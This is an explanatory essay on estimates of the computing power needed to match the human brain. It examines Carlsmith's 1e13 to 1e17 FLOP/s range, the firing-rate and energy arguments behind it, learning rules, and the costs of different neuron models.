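# Error Bars and Safety Margins in Estimates of the Computing Power Needed to Match the Human Brain

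## What is being estimated, and why the answers differ so much

To estimate the brain's computing power is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain. The mathematician John von Neumann offered an early figure in 1958, and many others have followed. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey page that the research group AI Impacts started in 2015 and last updated in 2019, lists estimates from 1e12 to 1e28 operations per second. The notation 1e12 means 10 to the power 12, or a one followed by twelve zeros. The highest estimate is therefore sixteen orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, above the lowest.

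The most thorough review of these figures is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote as a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). After consulting more than 30 experts, he judged figures between 1e13 and 1e17 plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He warned that he is a philosopher by training, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him probably leaned towards lower figures than their field as a whole.

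### The unit

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations it does per second. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about 35 hours to do 1e15.

A single current chip can perform 1e15 floating-point operations in about a quarter of a second. NVIDIA rates its Rubin processor at 4e15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and Google, Microsoft and Oracle already run Rubin machines in their cloud services, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). But the rating depends heavily on the number format. The same chip reaches 3.3e13 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 5e16 with 4-bit numbers, on the favourable assumption that it can skip many zeros in the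 4-bit case. The ratings for this one chip therefore span three orders of magnitude, even though its makers know its design completely. A brain estimate given in FLOP/s without a number format is ambiguous in the same way.

### How a neuron works

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A typical one has a cell body, a tree of dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride different inside and outside the cell, which leaves a voltage of about −70 millivolts across the membrane at rest. The membrane also contains ion channels, protein pores that let particular charged atoms through when open.

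Incoming signals nudge the neuron's voltage up or down. If it rises to about −55 millivolts, voltage-sensitive channels open, charge rushes in, and the voltage briefly shoots up. This pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon to its many endings. Each ending sits across a very thin gap from another cell, usually from one of its dendrites, at a junction called a synapse. When the spike arrives, calcium flows into the ending and can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the other side. The receptors open ion channels in the receiving cell, which shifts its voltage slightly.

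A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse, which Carlsmith calls a "spike through synapse". Modellers often summarise its expected effect on the receiving cell in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience over widely varying timescales, and these changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning.

Glia, the cells that feed, insulate and maintain neurons, may also process some information. Neurons release slower chemical signals that spread to whole groups of cells, and some pairs of neurons have direct electrical connections with no chemical step. One of the main differences between estimates is how much computing power they allow for modeling glia and these other signals.

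Carlsmith relies on a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues that found about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8 billion, and about 85 billion other cells. Synapses are harder to count. The usual figure is between 1e14 and 1e15, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, so any estimate that multiplies by the number of synapses starts with that tenfold uncertainty.

### Enough, least and equivalent

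People who ask how much computation it takes to match the human brain may be asking any of three questions. How much would be enough to do what the brain does? What is the least that could possibly do it? How much is the brain "equivalent" to?

Carlsmith asks the first question (task matching), which is how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, by whatever method. Such tasks include solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He uses an analogy to explain how this differs from the other two questions. If you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, and a brick bridge already stands there, you can count its bricks. If it has 100,000, you know that 100,000 are enough, though a better engineer might need far fewer. Similarly, a successful estimate based on the brain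 gives an upper bound on the minimum FLOP/s needed but doesn't show how far below that bound the minimum lies. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he expected the gap to be small for at least some tasks, those the brain performs nearly optimally using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

The phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has no definite meaning until someone says what the comparison is for. Carlsmith found that it can refer to the least computing power that could do the brain's tasks, the least that could do them in a way that resembles the brain's, or the least needed by any system that engineers or evolution could in fact discover. One of his tests for a definition is to apply it to an ordinary chip. The V100, a graphics processor common in AI work when he was writing, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. If "equivalent" meant the computing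 power needed to simulate every transistor, the V100 would be equivalent to far more FLOP/s than it performs, so the definition is flawed.

Emulation is more demanding than task matching. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use the word only for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They contrast it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The language model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation must include, so Zanichelli and colleagues call its hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

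Much of the sixteen-order-of-magnitude spread in the AI Impacts survey comes from mixing these questions. The survey's entries of 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s come from a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and correspond to three levels of biological detail. Its entry of less than 1e15 comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared AI systems with the portions of the brain that do similar jobs. Drexler could be right about the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, and the 1e25 figure could be right about emulating the brain down to the chemistry of its cells, so the ten orders of magnitude between them need not reflect any disagreement about the brain. AI Impacts also had not reviewed the older estimates it reproduced, and remarked that some did not look credible even on the surface.

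Recent papers define the question more carefully but still use different numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 1e15 to answer how much computation is needed to reproduce the brain's competence in a brain-like way. That question is close to a narrower one in his appendix, about a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 1e16 and describes the literature as spanning 1e15 to 1e17. It treats the "brain-equivalent" as a convenient unit of measurement and does not claim that a computer of that size would reproduce a mind.

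### Four ways to get a number

Carlsmith groups the estimates by method. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to preserve its abilities. He gives this method the most weight, and it produces his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales the computation used up to the whole brain. The limit method looks for an upper limit based on the brain's energy use, about 20 watts, and Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The communication method estimates how much information the brain moves around and infers its computing power from that. The best-known communication estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which treats the brain as a network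 and each synaptic event as one step along a link. It converts these steps to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in eight supercomputers, which gives about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. This assumes that the ratio in brains is similar, which AI Impacts did not investigate.

Most published estimates are mechanistic, and most of those multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate. This method has produced answers from 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second. In 1996, Robert Freitas assumed 1e10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times a second. That made 1e14 bits per second, which he divided into 64-bit words to get about 1e12 operations. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each and 100 signals a second, counted 5 bits per signal, and treated every bit as an operation, for a total of about 1e17. Their biological inputs differ by a factor of 500. The remaining factor of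 about 300 arises because Freitas counted 64 bits as one operation, while Bostrom counted five operations for every signal. Carlsmith adds that even agreement among such estimates would be weak evidence, because they share one approach and would all be wrong if it were wrong.

Newer work has not settled on a method either. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s, in 64-bit arithmetic. Its figures correspond to 86 billion neurons, times 1,000 to 10,000 operations each, times 1,000 to 2,000 repetitions per second. The last factor is the fastest a neuron could fire, given the time it takes to recover from each spike. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, and bases his estimate of synaptic computation on that rate, so the two calculations differ by at least a factor of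 1,000 in how often they assume computation is needed.

Choices like these matter more because neuroscientists mostly do not know what neurons are computing. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 models could reproduce specific behaviours. Better recordings alone may not solve this. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything, and the methods still failed to give a meaningful account of how the chip processed information.

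Because there is so little evidence, an expert's estimate depends a lot on their starting assumptions. Some of the people Carlsmith spoke to started with simple models that have had some success and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others assumed the cell's full complexity mattered unless shown that some of it could safely be left out. Neither group can easily provide the evidence the other wants. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, thought it very unlikely that a large number of neuroscientists would ever agree on a FLOP/s figure, partly because they study such different things with such different tools.

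### What FLOP/s leave out

A computer with enough FLOP/s may still be unable to match the brain, because it also has to store the relevant information and deliver it to the processors in time. Carlsmith makes the large assumption that memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data can move) are sufficient. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 1e14 to 1e15 bytes. One Rubin chip exceeds 1e15 FLOP/s but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take roughly 350 to 3,500 chips to hold the synapses. Processing power has also grown faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that between a leading supercomputer of 2004 and El Capitan, a leading machine of the 2020s, processing power rose about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold. They now regard memory and the links between chips as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains. Marblestone noted that the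 brain keeps its long-term memory in the same place as its computing, while a conventional computer might spend many additional operations finding and updating what it has stored.

The estimates also leave out the software and the resources needed to create it. Carlsmith's figures are only for running a system that already exists. In modern AI, most of the resources for creating a system go into training, in which the system runs over and over while an algorithm adjusts it. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much.

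### Why forecasters wanted the number

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made brain estimates famous by using them to predict when computers would match the brain. From the late 1980s onwards, they charted the growth of affordable computing power and read off the date when it would reach the level of the human brain. The obvious objection is that hardware does nothing without the right software, and both men responded to it. Moravec argued that computing power set the pace of AI, and Kurzweil gave a chapter of his 2005 book to the software problem.

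Open Philanthropy wanted the number for a different purpose. It was trying to forecast when advanced AI might arrive, so that it could decide which grants to make against the risks. Carlsmith's investigation grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) explains that Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was using brain estimates as one input to an estimate of the cost of training powerful AI systems. Training a system means running it many times, so the cost of running it helps to set the cost of training it. In such a forecast, reaching the brain figure no longer marks the arrival of advanced AI, because by Carlsmith's reckoning computers that existed in 2020 already covered the range he found plausible. He put their capacity at about 1e14 FLOP/s for $10,000 and 4e17 FLOP/s for $1 billion.

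## The basic count and the hundredfold cushion at the synapse

The mechanistic method starts with a multiplication. A human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that a spike arrives at each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. That makes 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. If a computer needs one FLOP to reproduce the effect of each event, it needs 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s in total. This is the baseline. To cover processes that one FLOP might miss, he then allows up to 100 FLOPs per event, which raises the top of the range to 1e17:

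- Low end: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- High end: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 1e17 FLOP/s

The range spans four orders of magnitude. The number of synapses and the firing rate each contribute a factor of ten, and better measurements could remove only those two factors. The remaining factor of 100 is a modelling allowance, and its size depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour a computer has to reproduce to perform the brain's tasks.

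### Why one operation might be enough

A program can imitate a synaptic event by adding the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP.

Artificial neural networks also multiply each input by its weight before adding, which makes two FLOPs per connection. But their inputs are graded numbers, which researchers often compare to firing rates. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a program can skip multiplying the weight by one or zero. And because a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, two FLOPs per rate is less than two per spike.

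The addition doesn't need to be very precise either. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage, and a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues that found at least 4.7 bits of information at each synapse, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Other work suggests that some synapses have only two distinguishable strengths, or one bit. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP. Recent writers still use the 2015 figure, sometimes inaccurately. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives it as 4.7 states per synapse, which would be only a little over 2 bits.

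### Why the firing rate is so low

Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, mainly because the brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to fire much more often. This average looks low because some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and electrodes in living animals often pick up several spikes a second from a single cell.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked out how many spikes the energy supply of the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can support. He measured energy in molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells use. The calculation runs as follows:

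1. Judging by the glucose it consumes, the neocortex uses about 3.4e21 ATP molecules a minute.
2. About half of this, 1.7e21, powers the pumps that move sodium and potassium across cell membranes.
3. The pumps spend 1.3e21 just holding cells at their resting voltage. That leaves 3.9e20 a minute to undo the effects of spikes.
4. Each spike costs the pumps about 2.2e9 molecules, largely because it sets off currents at thousands of synapses.
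5. Shared among 1.9e10 neurons, the supply pays for 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or roughly one spike every six seconds.

Lennie then changed several assumptions at once, all in ways that lower the energy used per spike, and still got an average of only 0.94 spikes per second. At an average of 1.8, by his best estimate, the neocortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13, it would use more than the whole body does.

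Electrode recordings tend to overstate average firing rates, because an electrode finds a neuron by its spikes and experimenters often miss the neurons that rarely fire. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* relies on evidence that about 90% of neurons are silent enough to escape notice, so it divides recorded averages by ten. This reduces the 3 to 18 spikes per second recorded in the visual areas of cats and macaques to 0.3 to 1.8. The correction is crude, since some cell types, including the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, are not silent in this way.

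AI Impacts also extended Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second to the whole brain and got 0.29. This estimate adds little, because it assumes that energy use is proportional to spiking, and Lennie attributed only 13% of the neocortex's energy to spikes. AI Impacts' overall best guess was 0.1 to 2. Carlsmith narrowed this to 0.1 to 1, partly because Lennie had meant 0.94 as an overestimate and partly to round to whole orders of magnitude.

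Most of the older estimates used much higher rates. In 1989 Ralph Merkle multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 1e16 operations per second. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2e16. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Merkle's figure would fall to between 1e14 and 1e15, and Kurzweil's to between 1e13 and 1e14. Carlsmith very strongly doubts that the average is 100 impulses a second. He thinks 10 is possible, but that would mean Lennie was wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and it would raise the high end of the estimate tenfold.

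### What newer measurements change

Recent work has revised several of Lennie's inputs. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that spikes use significantly less energy than the standard budgets predict, because the sodium that enters during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. This would let neurons fire more often, but only to a limited extent. In Lennie's budget, carrying the pulse through the cell uses 9.2e8 of the 2.2e9 molecules, so even if that step used no energy, the sustainable rate would rise only from 0.16 to about 0.27. The same review says that the budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the tiny sacs (vesicles) that hold neurotransmitter.

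Lennie also assumed 0.7 synapses per cubic micron of human cortex, the density that *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* gives for mice. Human tissue seems to have fewer. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* found 0.41 in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region important for memory, and cites 0.49 for part of the temporal lobe.

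If 0.41 held throughout the neocortex, each spike would set off fewer currents and use less energy, so Lennie's method would give about 0.20 spikes per second. But each spike would also reach fewer synapses, so the number of synaptic events per second would fall by about a quarter even though neurons fired more often.

Synapse count and firing rate are therefore not independent, because both draw on the same energy supply. Carlsmith suggests in a note that 10,000 synapses per neuron may not be compatible with the higher firing rates. Lennie's figures imply about 5e13 synaptic events per second in the neocortex. At the top of Carlsmith's baseline, 1e15 events per second, the synaptic currents alone would use more than half of the whole brain's energy. The high end of the "measured" part of the range pairs the highest synapse count with the highest firing rate, and a real brain probably can't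 have both.

Not all of the recent evidence supports a lower firing rate. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* puts the average for the whole brain at about 1 spike per second, also from an energy calculation. Much of the gap between this and Lennie's 0.16 comes from a disagreement about how much of the brain's power goes to generating spikes, which the paper puts at more than half. *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG* uses 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, but takes that range from earlier literature.

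Counts for individual neurons can also be high. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* cites about 13,000 incoming synapses, give or take 3,500, for excitatory neurons in one layer of the cortex. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* puts about 26,000 excitatory synapses on one modelled neuron, and notes that a common counting method may miss two-thirds of synapses. These are large cells. The average across the brain is much lower, because most neurons are in the cerebellum, where the most common type has comparatively few synapses.

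None of these revisions changes the baseline by close to a factor of 100. The modelling allowance is now less certain than the baseline.

### From 1 FLOP to 100

Adding a fixed weight to a voltage leaves out how the signal changes over time. The receiving cell's channels take time to open and close, so the synapse's conductance (how easily charge flows through it) rises and then decays. Timing can matter because two signals may set off a spike only if they overlap. Marblestone told Carlsmith that a model that ignores this rise and decay will get the wrong output.

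The electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar included the conductance in a 2010 estimate. He allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for a "second-order filter", a calculation that turns an instantaneous pulse into a smooth response. The response lasts 20 milliseconds, so this is two FLOPs per millisecond. He added at least one FLOP for multiplying by the weight and at least 10 for learning, for a total of roughly 50. With 2.4e14 synapses and 5 spikes per second at each, this gives about 6e16 FLOP/s. With Carlsmith's lower firing rates, it would give 1.2e15 to 1.2e16 FLOP/s.

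Carlsmith isn't sure what Sarpeshkar had in mind, but finds it plausible that the timing of conductances affects the brain's performance. Two of his experts, Marblestone and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, thought that a model could either summarise conductances fairly easily or leave them out. If many synapses on the same stretch of dendrite have conductances that decay at the same rate, a program can save computation by adding them all to one shared variable and calculating the decay once. This works less well if the synapses behave differently or sit in parts of the cell at different voltages.

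The simple model also leaves out chance. When a spike arrives, each vesicle releases its contents only with some probability, which averages below 0.1 at some endings and above 0.9 at others. Imitating this probably takes little computation, since the release follows a binomial distribution (the one that describes repeated coin tosses) and Christiano thought that a program could sample efficiently from an approximation of it. Most neural network models leave the randomness out. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in some computationally complex way.

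Newer anatomical work suggests that the randomness may be less important in humans. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* reports that some human cortical synapses have unusually large release sites and vesicle stores, which would fit with reliable release. This evidence is structural, not a measurement of how often release fails. More reliable synapses would also use more energy. Lennie assumed that half of all arriving spikes trigger no release, and if every spike triggered release, the energy supply in his estimate would support only about 0.1 spikes per second.

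Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves "some cushion" for anything Carlsmith might have missed, including a more complicated role for randomness. The 40 comes from one engineer's assumption, and no calculation supports the other 60. Sarpeshkar also meant his 40 as a lower bound, so Carlsmith's high figure is only two and a half times what his main source considered the minimum.

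### What learning adds

So far the weights have stayed fixed, but experience changes them in a real brain. Many tasks, such as tying shoelaces, are over before the slower changes can take effect, so a budget for those tasks could ignore them. But a budget for everything the brain can do has to include learning, because the brain can learn new tasks.

Carlsmith thinks that learning may nevertheless require very little computation, since much of it is slow. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on which many synapses sit) disappear and form in two weeks. If human synapses turn over at a similar rate, each receives at least two million spikes, on average, before it is replaced. A computer could use two million FLOPs for every replacement and still not double the baseline. Chemical signalling inside synapses is also slow, often taking seconds, and biologists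 call gene activation in a neuron "rapid" when it happens within minutes.

However, a synapse that changes strength only once an hour might do so on the basis of chemical variables that shift every few milliseconds, and a model may have to follow those variables to determine when the change should happen. One well-studied form of learning depends on whether the sending neuron fires just before or just after the receiving one, so the synapse has to be sensitive to timing differences of a few milliseconds.

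The amount of computation this takes depends on what the variables do between spikes. If a variable simply decays, a program can wait until the next spike to calculate how far it has decayed, so the computation still scales with the number of synaptic events. If the variable interacts continuously with others, the program may have to update it at every time step, however slow the final change is.

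Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith collected rough estimates of the computation that several candidate learning rules would need, mostly from conversations with experts. Most of these estimates are relative to a static network, meaning one with fixed weights.

| Learning rule | How it works | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | A synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, sometimes with a reward signal | 3 to 5 FLOPs per update |
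| Gradient descent | The system works out which small change to each weight would reduce its errors | About 2 times a static network |
| Node perturbation | The system makes random changes and keeps those that bring rewards | Less than 2 times, but learning takes longer |
| Benna and Fusi's synapses (2016) | Each synapse has several interacting variables, some fast and some slow | 2 to 30 times, very uncertain |
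| Second-order gradient descent | The system also uses the curvature of the error | Very large, and rises steeply with network size |

Gradient descent is the standard way to train AI systems. It takes about twice as much compute as running a static network, because after each forward pass the system passes information back through the network, which takes roughly as much compute again. Three of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted favoured estimates in this range, though others dispute that the brain could do anything like gradient descent. Christiano found it extremely implausible that the brain uses the second-order version, and Marblestone had seen no proposal for how it could. The neuroscientist Blake Richards doubted that the brain uses node perturbation, because it would need more experience than people get.

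Benna and Fusi's model is the best argument for a larger figure, because its extra variables, some fast and some slow, let a system learn new things and still keep old memories. Without them, synapses that change easily enough for learning would let new memories overwrite old ones. Kaplanis and colleagues tested the idea in artificial agents in 2018 and found that it reduced forgetting. They added 30 variables to each synapse, but their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. The wide range in the table reflects this gap between the number of variables and the running time.

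For learning as a whole, Carlsmith allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event. This range covers Sarpeshkar's 10 FLOPs and the Hebbian rules, and a number of his experts were sympathetic to figures between 1 and 100. It covers Benna and Fusi's model, which multiplies the synapse's compute by thirty, only if the rest of the synapse needs little compute. A one-FLOP synapse would then need 30 FLOPs, well within the range, but one that already needs Sarpeshkar's 41 FLOPs would need about 1,200, twelve times the maximum. Carlsmith acknowledges that treating learning as a multiplier on the more compute-intensive models would give higher numbers, as would Konrad Kording's suggestion that the brain also learns by adjusting its ion channels.

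He also uses energy to argue for a low figure. If more than half of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, less than half is left for learning, which suggests that learning would less than double the total. But he seems to have misread Lennie's breakdown. He adds 28% for maintaining the resting voltage of neurons, 13% for reversing the flow of charged atoms after spikes, and another 13% for "spiking itself", but in Lennie's paper the two 13% figures describe essentially the same energy use. The correct share for signalling is about 41%, so learning could multiply the total by up to 2.4. The correction is small, and the argument was already weak, because a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

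### A measurement, a judgement or a convention?

Carlsmith reached the same upper figure, 1e17 FLOP/s, for synaptic transmission, for learning and for each neuron's decision whether to fire, and his lower figures are nearly the same too. This agreement adds little support for the figures because the three calculations were not separate. In a note, Carlsmith explains that he started with 1 FLOP per synaptic event and then observed that a cushion of 10 to 100 times would cover various complications. He describes his low and high figures as "neither principled nor fully independent". Strictly, the three budgets add up to between 3e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s, but he thought such precision would be misleading for numbers this arbitrary.

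The firing rate and the number of synapses come from measurements, though uncertain ones. Starting with 1 FLOP is a judgement, though Carlsmith had arguments for it and some experts agreed with him. The upper limit of 100 is partly a judgement about which complications to cover and partly a convention of rounding up to a power of ten. Its main source is Sarpeshkar's estimate of the FLOPs needed for the conductance. Rounding would have given 100 whether that estimate was 15 or 90, so we can't learn much about the synapse from the limit.

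A convention can still be useful, like the brain-equivalent unit in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. But it is a mistake to treat 1e17 as a measured maximum, or to assume that the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 100 FLOPs per event.

To measure the allowance, researchers would need a working model of a brain circuit whose job they understood. They could then remove one detail at a time, such as the shape of the conductance or the randomness of release, until the model stopped doing that job. They can't yet run this test for most of the brain because they don't know what the circuits are for.

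## Dendrites and ion channels: how much one neuron may add

A synaptic event changes the receiving neuron's voltage only slightly. Whether that neuron spikes depends on all its inputs together. Carlsmith calls the process that turns those inputs into a spike or no spike a "firing decision", and he estimates the computing power it needs separately from that needed for the synapses.

Firing decisions may need a separate compute budget. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought they would be "in the noise" because the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons. But the synapse baseline counts a FLOP only when a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second at each synapse. A neuron's voltage changes continuously, so a program may have to update it every millisecond. Those thousand updates a second can take as much computation as all the neuron's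 synapses.

### What the standard models cost

Neuroscientists have models of the firing decision that range from a single operation to thousands of coupled equations. Four of the simpler ones treat the neuron as a single point, with no dendrites:

- A simple threshold unit, common in AI systems, adds up its inputs and passes on the total only if it exceeds zero.
- An integrate-and-fire model has a voltage that leaks away between inputs. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model emits a spike and resets.
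- The Izhikevich model, which Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003, has two equations. It reproduces behaviour that the basic integrate-and-fire model can't, such as firing that slows down under steady input.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates how different types of ion channel open and close, and derives the spike from the currents that flow through them.

| Model | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
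|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 0.1 (one every 10 ms) | 1e13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 | 5e14 to 1.3e15 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1.2e17 |

All but the first of these figures come from a comparison that Izhikevich published in 2004, which Carlsmith did not verify. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 90 times as many FLOPs as the Izhikevich model. Recalculating every tenth of a millisecond instead of every millisecond accounts for a factor of ten, and the ion-channel equations account for the remaining factor of nine.

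The table also assumes that a program updates every neuron at every time step, which may be wasteful. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then work out its spikes for the whole period. Rahul Sarpeshkar seems to have counted 1,200 FLOPs for a firing decision only when the neuron spikes. At Carlsmith's firing rates, this method would lower the Hodgkin-Huxley figure to between 1.2e13 and 1.2e14 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times less than in the table.

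Carlsmith considers the Izhikevich model a decent default. *Augmenting learning in neuro-embodied systems through neurobiological first principles* (2024) similarly rates it, along with a generalised integrate-and-fire model, as the best compromise between complexity and realism. Neither model represents dendrites.

### Why the high end stops at 1e17

Carlsmith uses the Hodgkin-Huxley figure, rounded to 1e17 FLOP/s, as his high end because he thinks the model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require. One reason is that simpler models predict real spikes fairly well. In one experiment he lists, an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory cell type in the cortex) and 82% of the spikes of an inhibitory cell.

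Those experimenters, however, injected a fluctuating current into the cell body, which bypassed the dendrites. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann* (2019), Druckmann, a neuroscientist, criticised a modelling competition that worked in a similar way. Its organisers generated the injected current by assuming that inputs arrive at random places and that dendrites simply add them up. If this is right, simple models are probably good enough, but the competition could not test the assumptions.

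More recently, Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested simple models without injecting current. The models covered neurons from several brain regions and species, and used only the measured dependence of each neuron's activity on each of its inputs separately. They assumed nothing about combinations of inputs, which makes them equivalent to simple artificial neurons, and they explained most of the variability in activity. This is good evidence that interactions between inputs are often unimportant, but weaker evidence about dendrites, because a record of which cells fired doesn't show where on the neuron their signals arrived or what the unexplained variability contributes.

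Simplified neurons can also reproduce some of the behavior of whole circuits. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them in biophysical detail. A version made entirely of point neurons gave consistent results. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach, and single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley-type models reproduce them. Very different settings for the channels and synapses give much the same rhythm, so a model doesn't need to match one exact set. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological details help the circuit switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do.

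Some of Carlsmith's experts also argued that a neuron receives and sends too little information to need much computation. He found this suggestive but incomplete, because a task with little input and output can still require a lot of computation. For example, factoring one number of about 800 bits took roughly 900 years of processor time, and a neuron may receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits every second.

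He also suspects that most computational neuroscientists with a view on the question would call the Hodgkin-Huxley model overkill. Druckmann expects most of his colleagues to dismiss detailed models too, but gives their opinion little weight. He thinks the field moved away from detailed models of single neurons because the necessary data are hard to collect, not because anyone showed that the details were unimportant.

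### How far a branching tree limits the cost

Besides delivering signals to the cell body, real dendrites make nearby inputs interact through their shape and electrical properties, and channels in their membranes can produce local spikes. In a 2017 study that Carlsmith cites, Moore and colleagues measured spikes in the dendrites of living animals and found rates five to ten times higher than in the cell body. Spikes take energy, so the dendritic ones probably do something useful.

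Dario Amodei suggested why even useful dendrites might add little computation. He thought that many of their effects amount to applying a nonlinear operation to the sum of a group of inputs (one whose output is not proportional to its input, such as a threshold). Because dendrites branch like a tree, each input belongs to one group, and each group's result passes towards the cell body, so there can be no more of these operations than there are inputs.

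Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allows one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear operation:

- **Point neuron:** 1,000 additions and one nonlinear operation take 1,010 FLOPs.
- **Neuron with ten dendritic subunits:** each subunit adds up 100 inputs and performs a nonlinear operation, for 1,100 FLOPs in total. The cell body then adds the ten results and performs a final nonlinear operation, for another 20. The total is 1,120 FLOPs.

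Each subunit adds only 11 FLOPs. Even if every input had its own subunit, the dendrites would add 11,000 FLOPs, about eleven times as many as the point neuron uses. Ten FLOPs is also generous for a nonlinear operation. If a one-FLOP threshold were enough, the dendrites would add at most about twice the point neuron's FLOPs.

Several experts favoured small increases. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), Eliasmith suggested that dendritic nonlinearities might only double the computation. He had found that his models of attention needed more neurons than seemed biologically realistic, and that certain dendritic nonlinearities would greatly reduce the number. Stephen Baccus, another of Carlsmith's experts, recalled an estimate that about five subunits per neuron would be enough.

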